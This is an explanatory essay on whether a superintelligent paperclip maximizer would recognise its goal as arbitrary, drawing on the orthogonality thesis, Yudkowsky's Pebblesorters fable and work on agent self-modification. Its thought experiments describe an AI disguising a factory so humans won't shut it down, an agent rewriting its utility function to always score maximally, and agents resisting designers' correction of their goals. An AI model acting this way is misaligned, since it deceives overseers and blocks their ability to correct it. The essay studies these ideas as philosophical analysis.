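# What it means to call a final goal arbitrary

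## What is claimed when a superintelligence is said to see that its goal is arbitrary?

The paperclip maximizer, often nicknamed Clippy, is an imagined artificial agent whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in 2003. Clippy is a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds humans in virtually every field. In the usual telling, it turns the planet, including the people on it, into paperclips without bearing anyone ill will.

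A common reaction to the story is that such a clever mind would notice that its silly goal is arbitrary and drop it. Some computer scientists and philosophers defend this reaction, while critics think it rests on a confusion. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "arbitrary", which people use for anything from an inconsistency in a goal to an odd history behind it.

### The complaint about Clippy

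Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI to work on product safety, expressed this reaction in a 2023 blog post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He pointed out that people who fear Clippy also assume it would understand human moral philosophy far better than any human does, because that would help it deceive us all. Yet in their story the machine would "never once use all that learning to question its paperclip directive".

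Aaronson grants that such a machine is possible but denies that it is trivial. He notes that some people with enormous IQs and a real command of philosophy and science now care mostly about heroin, but says that when intelligence and goals diverge that far, somebody or something usually had to separate them. Drawing largely on history, he argues that education has improved what people want as well as their skill at getting it, and he gives it some of the credit for the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. This evidence is about humans, who already have a good deal of fellow feeling for education to build on, and Aaronson anticipates the reply that human comparisons may not apply to machines. He also calls himself "just enough of a moral realist" to think that a machine that pursued wisdom would not harvest people for their iron. (Moral realists hold that some moral claims are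 true whatever anyone thinks.) In the comments under a later post, *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he disclaims any confidence in moral realism and asks only that it be considered a possibility.

*The Collapse of Fixed Goals*, a blog post from December 2025, argues that goals do not stay fixed in a mind that thinks about them. It is responding to readers who ask of a reflective machine, "why won't it still maximize something arbitrary?" To pursue paperclips, an agent must decide what counts as a paperclip, when the instruction applies and what it may sacrifice along the way. The post argues that these decisions will change as the agent learns more about the world and the people who gave the instruction. The forum post *The Superwisdom Thesis* goes further, claiming that a system that keeps improving itself "cannot maintain arbitrary, destructive goals" because the pattern recognition that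 lets it improve also lets it recognize objective value.

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a person who had grown up with the goal of counting sand grains or maximizing paperclips could reflect on that goal and revise it. They conclude that an intellect far greater than a human's should be able to do the same.

### Final goals, intelligence and reflection

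A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone who likes orange juice and opens the car door in order to drive to the supermarket and buy some. The taste is reason enough to drink the juice, but hardly anyone opens a car door just for the sake of opening it.

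Decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, keeps the two apart by means of two quantities. A utility function *u* gives each outcome *o* a number according to how much the agent likes it. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*),

that is, the utility of each outcome times its probability if the agent takes the action, summed over all the outcomes. News that the supermarket has run out of juice lowers the probability of coming home with juice, and so lowers the expected utility of the trip. It leaves *u* alone, because the shopper likes juice as much as before. On this picture Clippy can learn everything there is to know, moral philosophy included, and all of that learning goes into the probabilities. The paperclips sit in *u*.

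Humans, by contrast, can come to value a means partly for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a driver who, after a hundred trips to the same shop, has grown fond of the route and would miss it after moving away. The way people come to change their goals is therefore an unreliable guide to how an agent that fits the textbook pattern would behave. But nobody knows whether a real superintelligence would fit that pattern, and Aaronson suspects that future systems may have partial or malleable goals, as he thinks ChatGPT does.

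In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states what he calls the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." This means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi forever, or making paperclips.

Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis in several ways. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent might have that skill and still not be fully rational in some richer sense, or fail to grasp the moral facts, if there are any. A very simple system could not hold very complicated motives, because it would not have enough memory, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about logical possibility,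 and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

Another page of the same supplement, *Orthogonality*, supports this claim with an argument that starts from instrumental goals. A person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family works out how to make a great many of them. Reflecting that cubes are boring does not make this person give up. In some other mind, the same mental machinery could steer actions directly, without a further goal such as feeding a family. Such a mind might get full marks in a written ethics exam and still choose whichever option yields the most cubes.

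This replies fairly directly to Aaronson. Clippy's mastery of moral philosophy is an ability to answer certain questions correctly, and nothing so far connects those answers to what Clippy does. But the argument shows at most that such a mind could exist, which Aaronson had already granted.

The complaint about Clippy also depends on the notion of a reflecting agent, one that can represent, assess and change its own goals. A chess program does none of these things. Müller and Cannon think that the orthogonality thesis is about something closer to the chess program, an agent that finds ways to reach a given goal "but who would not reflect on that goal". The philosopher Leonard Dung disagrees in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, arguing that a superintelligence may know which final goal is morally adequate and be able to reconsider its own, but that in most situations it has no instrumental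 reason to switch.

Bostrom's paper argues that an agent has a reason to protect its present final goals from alteration, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. The paper lists some exceptions. An agent might rewrite its goals so that trading partners can trust it, or to please (or frustrate) others who care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and will hardly ever matter. Discovering that a goal is arbitrary is not on the list, although it could perhaps lead an agent to change that goal if the agent has a final goal about its own goals.

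### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the case against Clippy runs as follows.

1. Clippy's final goal is arbitrary.
2. A very intelligent agent would recognize that the goal is arbitrary.
3. Recognizing this would give the agent a motive to drop the goal.
4. So the agent would drop it.

Aaronson never sets it out this way, and his last line would be weaker, something like "would quite likely drop it". *The Superwisdom Thesis* comes close to asserting all four, with objective value as what paperclips lack.

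Other arguments reach the same conclusion as this one and are easily mistaken for it. In *The Collapse of Fixed Goals*, the machine abandons literal paperclip-making because its understanding of the instruction changes, which would also happen with a sensible goal. (Yudkowsky and Soares would object that an AI can fully understand what its makers wanted and still not want it.) In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) rejects the paperclip scenario for today's language models, arguing that they absorb human values along with human knowledge from human writing. He argues that such a model, if asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, would never think of feeding human flesh into the factory. Here the machine has no alien goal to recognize as arbitrary, so the argument does not rely on line 3.

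The step from line 3 to line 4 has a gap, because an agent with some reason to drop a goal may have a stronger motive to keep it. Müller and Cannon consider how a superintelligence might keep its goals even if it had general intelligence like ours. It might be unable or unwilling to reflect on them, it might reflect but never revise them, or it might revise them but fail to act accordingly. They find all of this implausible, because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision. But this shows only that a general intelligence can change its goals after thinking about them. It is much weaker evidence for line 3, which is about what one particular discovery would move an agent to do.

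Müller and Cannon's main objection to the standard argument for AI risk is that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will escape human control assumes a general intelligence like that of humans but greater, while the claim that any goal is possible concerns only the narrower skill of finding means to a given end. If they are right, both premises may be true, each in its own sense of "intelligence", and the conclusion still does not follow.

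The case against Clippy is open to the same charge about the word "arbitrary". In line 1 the goal has a certain property, in line 2 the agent recognizes that property, and in line 3 this recognition gives the agent a motive. The property must be the same in all three lines. Suppose someone defends line 1 by pointing out that Clippy has no reason for wanting paperclips beyond the fact that it wants them, and defends line 3 by pointing out that people often give up a goal once they see that it clashes with everything else they care about. Both observations may well be true, but having no further reason for a goal is different from having a goal that clashes with one's other concerns. Clippy cares only about paperclips, so it has no other concerns for the goal to clash with.

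### Any goal at all

In mathematics, "arbitrary" is a neutral word. "Let *x* be an arbitrary number" means that *x* can be any number and the proof will still hold. Much of the writing on machine goals uses the word in this way. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends a slightly narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. Its abstract sets out to show that superintelligent agents "with essentially arbitrary goals can exist", and the published version, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, keeps the wording. Feeding the hungry and making paperclips are both arbitrary goals in this sense, and Armstrong is not calling either of them silly.

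The structure of the argument supports this, since it uses a goal G that stands for any goal, just as *x* stood for any number. Armstrong begins with AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power that pursues whatever utility function it is given about as well as any agent could. AIXI could never run on a real machine, so Armstrong then asks whether agents that could exist in the real world can have the same range of goals. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they can't. That person must hold that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. They must also hold that a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources who shared goal G would fail to build such an algorithm, as would a human society that tried for a million years.

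Armstrong uses "essentially" to exclude goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be an idiot!") and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent could hardly function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or five years to check each time.

On this reading, the four-step argument fails at line 3. Line 1 now means only that paperclips are one of the many things an agent might pursue. A superintelligence would certainly recognize this, but the same is true of every goal it could switch to, so recognizing it gives the superintelligence no motive to switch.

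Writers sometimes slip from the neutral use of "arbitrary" into others. After quoting Bostrom on bizarre goals, Müller and Cannon describe the view as one on which "any goal is as good as any other", though Bostrom had claimed only that an agent could have more or less any goal. The LessWrong article *Orthogonality Thesis* explicitly warns against this reading, saying that the thesis describes which agents are possible and does not imply that paperclips are worth making or that all moralities are on an equal footing. Another slip is from possibility to probability. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible from the much stronger claim that all pairings are about equally likely.

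A third post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, concedes that a genius paperclip maximizer exists in the space of possible minds, but doubts that "arbitrary dumb goals" are a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. Pairing "arbitrary" with "dumb" makes it a criticism.

### Seven faults a goal might have

A critic who calls Clippy's goal arbitrary needs a standard to measure it against. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an argument between two birds, whose species finds it simply correct to have a prime number of stones in the nest. When one bird objects that this makes their nests arbitrary, the other replies that it depends on what "arbitrary" means. It points out that a bird can't change its taste for vanilla seed on a whim, but no fact outside the bird makes vanilla tastier than chocolate. People who call a final goal arbitrary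 may have any of the following faults in mind.

| The alleged fault | An example |
|---|---|
| The goal fails the agent's own standards. | A smoker craves cigarettes and wishes to be rid of the craving. |
| The goal fails human standards. | People find it pointless to count the sand on Boracay, whatever the counter makes of it. |
| The goal treats like cases differently. | The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. |
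| The goal is needlessly complex. | An agent wants paperclips, except blue ones, except in leap years. |
| The goal is groundless, with no further reason behind it. | Asked why it wants paperclips, Clippy can only answer that it does. |
| The goal has an accidental origin. | A slip in the training data leaves an agent wanting paperclips instead of paper. |
| The goal lacks objective worth. | A universe full of paperclips is no better than one without any, whatever anyone wants or thinks. |

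A goal can have one of these features without the others. Clippy's goal seems pointless to people, but it can be stated in a few words, and Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like that than one with human-like values. The human sense of humor is elaborate, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute it to an unusual turn in human evolution, but by human standards there is little wrong with it. Someone who drinks orange juice for the taste may have no further reason for liking the taste, yet like it just as much on Tuesdays as on any other day.

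## Arbitrary by whose standards?

People who call Clippy's goal silly are comparing it with what people care about. Clippy could agree that its goal falls short by that standard, just as a tall man could agree that he is too tall for a child's bicycle. But agreeing would not obviously give Clippy any motive to change.

### A missing justification

In 2008 Yudkowsky tried to explain what "arbitrary" means without using the word or any synonym for it. This is hard because rocks, leaves and people who pull children off train tracks are all made of particles obeying the same physical laws, and nothing visible marks some of them as arbitrary. So he turned to psychology and asked what happens in a mind when something strikes it as arbitrary.

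Yudkowsky's answer is that a thought feels arbitrary when it is the kind we expect to come with a justification and we find none in our minds. Suppose someone announces that the probability of life on Mars is 6.203 × 10⁻²³. Yudkowsky would call that a rather arbitrary number. He would not object to "less than 1%", because he has some idea of what might support such a rough estimate. We expect someone who gives four significant digits to have very detailed information, and the speaker hasn't offered any.

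On this account a rock doesn't feel arbitrary, because nobody expects a rock to come with a justification. Both the expectation and the failed search for one happen in the judge's mind, so the feeling can be mistaken. One reader gave the example of someone who treats a car as a point mass of seven grams. That number seems arbitrary, but 683 kilograms probably wouldn't, even if the speaker owns no car and made up both figures. Yudkowsky accepts the step from "this feels arbitrary" to "this is arbitrary" for nearly all everyday purposes. That seems safe enough with the Mars estimate, since the speaker and the listener have much the same idea of what would support a probability, but it is less safe when the two minds have little in common.

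The account relies on the term "justification", which Yudkowsky also defines by what minds do. A mind treats X as a justification for Y if adding X to its contents would lead it to add Y, or to hold Y more strongly. It becomes more confident of a belief, or wants an act or goal more. Wet pavement makes people more confident that it rained, and the news that a child is on the tracks makes them want to pull the child off. The definition is loose, since an advertising jingle can make people want a soft drink without justifying anything. Yudkowsky meant it as a first step that might help a machine find out what a particular human counts as a justification.

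Even on this loose definition, whether a justification works depends on the mind considering it. "This would make more paperclips" is enough to make Clippy want to do something, but it doesn't motivate most humans. Yudkowsky concludes that no justification would persuade every possible mind, and that differently built minds may apply their own versions of the label "arbitrary" to different things. Humans expect a reason for wanting paperclips but rarely ask why anyone would want to be happy, while Clippy might do the reverse.

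### Not arbitrary relative to what?

The philosopher Donald Hubin reached a similar view by a different argument in *Irrational Desires* (1991). He thinks a basic desire, meaning one that does not derive from another desire together with beliefs, cannot be irrational in a way that stops it from giving its owner a reason to act. One charge he considers is that some desires are arbitrary, and he points out that arbitrariness is relative.

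A person might prefer that a pain fall on somebody else rather than on them. There may be no moral reason for this preference, in which case the fact that the pain would otherwise be their own is morally arbitrary. But that fact is not arbitrary by the standard of prudence, which is concern for one's own good, and it is certainly not arbitrary by the standard of the person's own desires. Just as "nearby" tells us little until we know what the thing is near to, "arbitrary" tells us little until we know which standard is meant.

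Hubin challenges Parfit's argument about the man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. It is easy to make up a standard that condemns any given set of desires, and another that approves of it, at least if the desires are consistent. So a critic who calls a desire irrational because it is arbitrary by some standard must also show that rationality requires everyone to use that standard. The critic might try to show this by arguing that the standard itself is not arbitrary, but Hubin then asks, "Not arbitrary relative to what standard of evaluation?" Any answer brings in another standard, which needs the same defense.

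It is fair to ask anyone who says that paperclips are simply an arbitrary thing to want whose standards they are using. Hubin admits that this question does not prove that no standard for goals could be binding on everyone. He thinks his view is plausible enough at the start that his opponents should have to offer a theory, and he argues that three prominent ones fail.

The question may also count against standards we already accept. Someone could ask why our beliefs should follow the evidence and not tea leaves, yet most of us think a person who ignores the evidence is irrational, and we don't wait for a further standard to confirm it. Hubin accepts a standard of rationality for actions. He describes a gambler who cares only about winning and knows that the events in a series are independent, yet bets in a way that would make sense only if they weren't. Hubin says this is irrational even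 though all the gambler's beliefs are in order. A critic could ask why this standard binds everyone if no standard for basic desires does. A natural reply is that the gambler wants to win, and the bet is a bad way to do that. It is hard to criticize Clippy's goal in a similar way, because Clippy cares about nothing except paperclips.

Hubin thinks that things can be intrinsically desirable in a moral, aesthetic or even military sense, by standards that don't depend on what any one person values. But he suggests that a basic desire that fails to meet such a standard is mistaken rather than irrational. Clippy could want the wrong thing while reasoning perfectly well, just as a careful reasoner with misleading evidence can believe something false.

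### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a fable Yudkowsky published in 2008, is about a species with a passion for sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The Pebblesorters believe the only good reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to sort pebbles. They agree that heaps of 23 or 29 are correct, but they can't explain why. Yudkowsky doesn't say so in the fable, but the correct sizes are prime numbers, which can be divided evenly only by themselves and 1.

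The Pebblesorters have a history of something like moral progress. Long ago a leader named Biko declared heaps of 91 correct, and crowds of followers built them. Over the centuries the best-educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong (it is 7 times 13), and they scattered all those heaps, including Biko's original, which was made of gemstones. Much later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, the two factors of 1,957. Some cynics, the Heap Relativists, maintain that opinions about heaps only change with fashion.

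The Pebblesorters are about to build self-improving AI. The Heap Relativists warn that it might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Almost everyone else finds this ridiculous, because they think a mind with a planet-sized brain would see at once which heaps are correct. If Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, they reason, it would eventually have become clever enough to notice the error and changed its goal to heaps of 101 or 103. As evidence, they point out that richer and better-educated civilizations have made better heaps. The Pebblesorters' closest animal relatives make only heaps of 2 and 3 and sometimes an incorrect 9, and fish make none.

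This is the complaint about Clippy with pebbles in place of human concerns, and the appeal to history has the same form as Aaronson's argument from education. The Pebblesorters did get better at telling which heaps are correct, but everyone who made that progress already cared about correct heaps, so their history doesn't show what learning would do to a mind that didn't. Even if Biko's machine had known from its first day that 91 is 7 times 13, it would have kept making heaps of 91, because nobody had built it to care about primes.

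One reader objected that a superintelligence would easily spot the pattern the Pebblesorters had missed, so a machine programmed to build "correct" heaps would never build heaps of 8. This is true, so intelligence does help once a machine has the right goal. But it would not lead Biko's machine to build correct heaps, because that machine's goal was heaps of 91.

The fable's Heap Relativists are also wrong. They are right that an AI might build heaps of 8, but not that the correctness of a heap is only a matter of fashion. A judgment can depend on a standard without being a matter of opinion. Biko made a mistake by the standard that Pebblesorters actually care about, and 91 would still not be prime if all of them had gone on admiring it.

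To keep the two species' standards apart, Yudkowsky puts a "p-" in front of the Pebblesorters' words. A heap of 19 is p-correct and a heap of 38 is not. Something is p-arbitrary if a Pebblesorter would expect it to have a p-justification and it has none. To a human, splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is arbitrary, because one would expect a reason for it and there isn't any. It is not p-arbitrary, because the two new heaps are p-correct. Humans don't find music arbitrary, but the Pebblesorters find it p-pointless because it doesn't help anyone sort pebbles. A galaxy full of happy people who never sorted pebbles would strike them as utterly p-arbitrary.

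Once both species understand both sets of words, they can agree on all of this. A human can accept that music is p-pointless, and a Pebblesorter can accept that sorting pebbles is pointless. Neither has shown that the other is mistaken or said anything that would make the other want to change its ways.

### Is this relativism?

Yudkowsky nevertheless insists that human morality is not arbitrary, and that humans are better than Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives. Many readers had trouble reconciling this with the fable. They pointed out that a Pebblesorter could make the same speech with the same confidence by replacing "better" with "p-better" and "lives" with "heaps". To these readers, that was moral relativism, the view that moral claims hold only relative to the standards of a society or a person, with no independent standard to decide between them.

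One reader compared it to time in physics. Five years may pass on Earth while only one passes on a fast spaceship. We could decree that "time" means Earth time and that the crew has lived through one "s-year". Then everyone could agree that five years had passed, but time would be as relative as before. Another reader thought that the whole point of morality was to settle conflicts between groups with different interests, and that if it can't, the better-armed group will win.

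Yudkowsky replies that relativism is a view about disagreements, and that humans and Pebblesorters don't disagree. Two people disagree when they give different answers to the same question, but humans ask what is right and Pebblesorters ask what is p-right. Each species could answer the other's question correctly if it tried, and no human disputes which heaps are prime. One reader offered a version of this argument that Yudkowsky welcomed, saying that calling him a relativist about morality because Pebblesorters care about primes is like calling him a relativist about primes because humans care about morality.

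Yudkowsky argues that the two species could go to war over the galaxy without disagreeing about anything, even if they seemed to disagree. Humans act against natural selection whenever they use contraception, but they don't dispute any claim with it and couldn't persuade it to change. Game theory deals with agents whose goals conflict, and doesn't assume that they must come to agree.

The reply does rule out one bad inference, from "some other mind would find this arbitrary" to "this is arbitrary". If "wrong" has a definite meaning when humans use it, then whether cruelty is wrong does not depend on what Pebblesorters think of it. The symmetry remains, however. The critics' main point was that no neutral argument would persuade a Pebblesorter, and Yudkowsky himself insists on this. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call such a view relativism. Someone who believes that certain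 things are worth pursuing for every mind would have to reject the symmetry itself, and the fable does not show that this person is wrong.

The reply also has more trouble with disagreements among humans. If "right" refers, for each speaker, to whatever that speaker's mind would settle on after enough thought, then Bob and Sally might argue about abortion for years without discussing the same question. Yudkowsky doesn't accept this, and says that moral disagreement, error and progress among humans led him to his theory. But the theory can accommodate them only if human minds are similar enough for people to be asking the same question, and some of his readers doubted that they are. This doubt matters a good deal for human ethics but hardly affects the case of Clippy, which isn't asking anything like the human question.

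So the first two steps of the case against Clippy are true, but the third is unsupported. Clippy's goal is arbitrary by human standards, and a superintelligence would know that. It would also know that human goals are arbitrary by the standard of paperclips. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a machine we accuse of having an arbitrary goal could make the same complaint about us. Neither complaint gives the other side a motive to change its goals.

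### The saucer of mud and the radios

Perhaps the human reaction to Clippy should count for more than this. When a goal makes no sense to us at all, that might be a sign that something is wrong with it. Some philosophers have argued that a desire nobody can make sense of gives no reason to act on it.

Their standard example is the saucer of mud, which comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. In a 1971 book that Hubin discusses, Richard Norman calls this want unintelligible until the person says what is desirable about the mud, for instance that it smells enjoyable or gives a feeling of possessing something. Until then, "I just want it" is no reason to get the mud. Once the person has said this, the reason is that the mud smells good, not that the person wants it. This fits the way people usually talk. If you ask a friend why she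 is learning Finnish and she says "because I want to", you will probably feel that she hasn't answered.

Warren Quinn, another philosopher, imagined a man with a strange disposition to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought that the disposition gave him no reason to turn on radios, not even a weak one. It explains what he does but doesn't make it sensible. If Clippy's goal is just a disposition to bring about paperclips, Clippy is in the same position.

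Hubin replies to Norman by distinguishing the ways a want might be unintelligible. He calls the person who wants the mud Scarlet. At first we may not know what she wants. If she believes that owning a saucer of mud brings honor, she presumably wants to own one and may not care about holding it. If she believes that mud in the hand keeps poltergeists away, she wants to hold it, no matter who owns it. Asking what the mud is for helps settle this, which may be why we feel we have to ask. But if we find out in some other way that she wants this particular saucer of mud in her personal possession at all times, and for no further reason, then we know exactly what she wants.

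We still don't know how she came to want it, but Hubin thinks this doesn't matter, since we can understand what someone believes without knowing what caused the belief. He grants that Scarlet's want is unintelligible in one more sense, because we lack what he calls sympathetic understanding. If she told us that the mud came from Tara and reminded her of her land, we would see what part it played in her life. Without some such story we remain puzzled, but Hubin says the puzzle is more about Scarlet than about her desire, and that we can still see that picking up the saucer would give her what she wants. He argues that Norman has confused understanding why someone has a desire with understanding why it is rational for her to act on it.

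The distinction seems right, and it explains why bafflement is a poor test. How baffled we are depends largely on how much the other mind has in common with ours. The Pebblesorters, for example, are as baffled by humor as we are by their heaps. We understand the wish to avoid pain because nearly everyone has it, not because it rests on a deeper reason that Scarlet's wish lacks. On Hubin's view, no basic desire has a further reason behind it.

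It is less clear that Hubin has answered Quinn. He says Scarlet seems to have a reason to hold the mud if she wants to, while to Quinn the man seemed to have no reason to turn on the radios. These are opposite intuitions about fairly similar cases. They may be compatible if Scarlet cares about her mud and the man with the radios has something more like a tic. In a footnote, Hubin allows that fleeting desires may not generate reasons if nothing we value supports them, and he suggests that "intrinsic valuing" might be a better term for what he has in mind. Clippy's goal is not fleeting, and Clippy organizes everything it does around that goal. But it is hard to say whether Clippy values paperclips or only has a very persistent and well-planned version of the tic.

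Suppose that Quinn is right and that Clippy has no reason to make paperclips. Clippy could still keep making them, just as the man in Quinn's example keeps going from radio to radio. Quinn's point depends on the man's disposition still moving him when he has no good reason to act on it. A real person in that state would probably be upset to discover it, because he would rather sleep or get to work on time, and he might see a doctor. Clippy has nothing else it would rather do. The argument from unintelligible wants may show that something is wrong with Clippy as an agent, but it doesn't give Clippy a motive to stop.

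### Knowing a standard without using it

The *Orthogonality Thesis* article explains how a machine could understand the human verdict completely and not care, which many people find hard to believe. It treats values as orderings. Someone who says that going outside is better than staying in is ranking one option above another, and human talk of what is good or better draws on such an ordering. Clippy chooses by a different ordering, in which outcomes with more paperclips rank higher. It could predict with extreme accuracy what people will say about the human ordering and still make all its choices by its own.

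In the formula for expected utility, Clippy's utility *u*(*o*) is the number of paperclips in outcome *o*. Let *h*(*o*) be the score that humans would give the same outcome. Clippy may know *h*(*o*) for every outcome, but *h* does not appear in the formula. This knowledge can affect Clippy's choice only through the probabilities, because what people think affects what they do.

Suppose Clippy is choosing between two factories. The first would make a billion paperclips, but people will find it pointless and wasteful, and there is only a 20 percent chance that they will let it run. The second looks like an ordinary office supplier and would make 600 million, with a 90 percent chance that nobody interferes. If a factory that people shut down makes nothing, the expected yield is 200 million paperclips for the first and 540 million for the second, so Clippy builds the second. Clippy took into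 account that people would find the first factory pointless, but only because they might shut it down. If nobody had been around to interfere, it would have built the first factory, knowing just as well what people would have thought of it.

Readers of the fable are in much the same position toward the Pebblesorters. They know which heaps are p-correct, in one way better than the Pebblesorters do, because they can name the pattern. They can predict that a heap of 91 will horrify any educated Pebblesorter, but few readers feel any urge to scatter one themselves.

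The *Orthogonality Thesis* article treats the claim that human values are better justified than Clippy's as an appeal to another ordering, one that ranks whole systems of values by how justified they are. Clippy doesn't choose by that ordering either. The article also warns against picturing Clippy as the champion of a rival moral system, since Clippy only has to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would produce. When Clippy turns someone into paperclips, we learn only that this makes more paperclips, because Clippy never considered what a human life is worth. Its indifference therefore doesn't show that human values lack justification. Clippy also judges changes to its own code by how many paperclips would result.

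*Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, responds to people who feel that the story makes the machine out to be an idiot. Its example is again a machine that wants titanium cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the machine is correctly working out what leads to the most cubes, and that these people mistake this for a failed attempt to work out what it should pursue. The machine can know everything there is to know about happiness, including that happiness is not a cube, and it doesn't have to avoid thinking about it.

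However rich such a machine is, it has no motive to spend even a little on indulging us if our wishes count for nothing in its utility function, unless doing so gets it more of what it does want. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with a dialogue between two birds. One hopes that advanced aliens would spend a tiny fraction of their wealth on putting the correct number of stones in the birds' nests. The other replies that correct nests wouldn't be a priority for the aliens at all, not even a low one.

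A critic might answer that Clippy only predicts when people will say "pointless" and doesn't really understand what they mean, because anyone who truly understood would be moved. The *Orthogonality Thesis* article replies that lacking this kind of understanding would not make Clippy less capable or its predictions less accurate, and that Clippy would need no special twist in its mind to avoid being moved. This doesn't show that no such understanding exists. But the complaint about Clippy was that such a clever mind would be bound to see the point, and the critic is now asking for a kind of understanding that a mind could apparently lack without being any less clever.

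It would be different if human opinion were part of what the agent wanted. Imagine a machine whose final goal is to make things that people will, on reflection, be glad to have. The machine and its makers assumed that this meant paperclips, so it has been making them. If it then learns that people find the paperclips pointless, it has a strong motive to stop. It can do so without changing its final goal, because the paperclips were only a means.

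## How could a goal fail by the agent's own standards?

A machine that wants to please people has a motive to stop making unwanted paperclips, because they fail by a standard it already uses. Clippy doesn't want to please anyone, but its goal might still fail by another standard Clippy holds. Whether Clippy would then change the goal depends on how it judges such a change.

### Gandhi and the pill

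The *Orthogonality Thesis* article gives the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he knows that taking it would lead him to murder people, and he thinks that would be bad. After taking the pill he might be quite satisfied with the murders, but this doesn't tempt him, because he is deciding with the values he has now.

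The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *U* be the agent's present utility function and *V* a new one that it could adopt. The agent adopts *V* only if

E[*U* | adopt *V*] > E[*U* | keep *U*],

where E stands for an expected value. The left side is the score the agent expects if it spends its future pursuing *V*, and the right side is the score it expects if it goes on pursuing *U*. Both scores are measured by *U*.

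Suppose Clippy expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only 1,000, for people's offices, if it switches to promoting human welfare. It keeps its goal, however much good the switch would do, because *U* counts only paperclips. Clippy would change its goal if that led to more paperclips. For example, it would become a friend of humanity if a powerful rival credibly offered 2,000,000 paperclips in return. But it would do so for the paperclips, and an agent with a perfectly sensible goal would also give up that goal if doing so served it better.

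The article argues that this reasoning doesn't carry over to beliefs. If it did, someone who thinks the sky is green could refuse ever to change their mind, on the grounds that believing it to be blue would be a mistake. But an agent that thinks the sky is probably green can see that it would do better to look at the sky and believe what it sees, because its plans will work better if they fit the actual world. By its own present standards, it has a reason to let evidence change its beliefs. Clippy has no similar reason to let evidence change its goal, because it can't expect more paperclips from a policy of giving up on paperclips whenever a sensor gives a certain reading.

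### Three kinds of agent

Not every agent would follow Gandhi's rule. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared three ways an agent could evaluate a change to itself. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. They assume it can choose any utility function, which exaggerates what a real agent could do.

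Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. They proved that such an agent's best plan is to adopt a utility function that gives everything the top score. They imagine a chess program that is rewarded for winning and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic program would make the function return 1 whatever happens, and would then only have to make sure that nobody changed it back.

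An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but doesn't recognize that a new goal would change how it acts. Because it expects to act the same either way, it is indifferent to changes to its goal and may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts that it would act on any new goal it adopted. Gandhi reasons this way. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original utility function. A realistic chess program would not exploit the bug, because a player that gets full marks whatever happens will win fewer games. It might still rewrite its code to run faster.

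The proof covers only the situations that the agent gets into, so a later version might behave badly in circumstances that never arise. Everitt and colleagues also admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original standard. The result is still useful because it shows that, to keep its goal, an agent must foresee what changing itself would lead to and judge this by the goal it has now. They also point out that a realistic agent given the wrong goal would resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

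The hedonistic agent does drop its goal, but this doesn't support the complaint about Clippy, because the agent isn't responding to anything wrong with paperclips. It would drop the goal of feeding the hungry just as readily, and for a new goal that anything at all would satisfy.

In their proof, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the utility function can depend on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, but not on which goals it has. Their result therefore doesn't cover an agent that cares about its own goals.

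### A wish for a better goal

People often have second-order preferences, or preferences about which preferences or goals to have, such as a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes. Clippy as usually described has no such preferences, but we can imagine a version that does.

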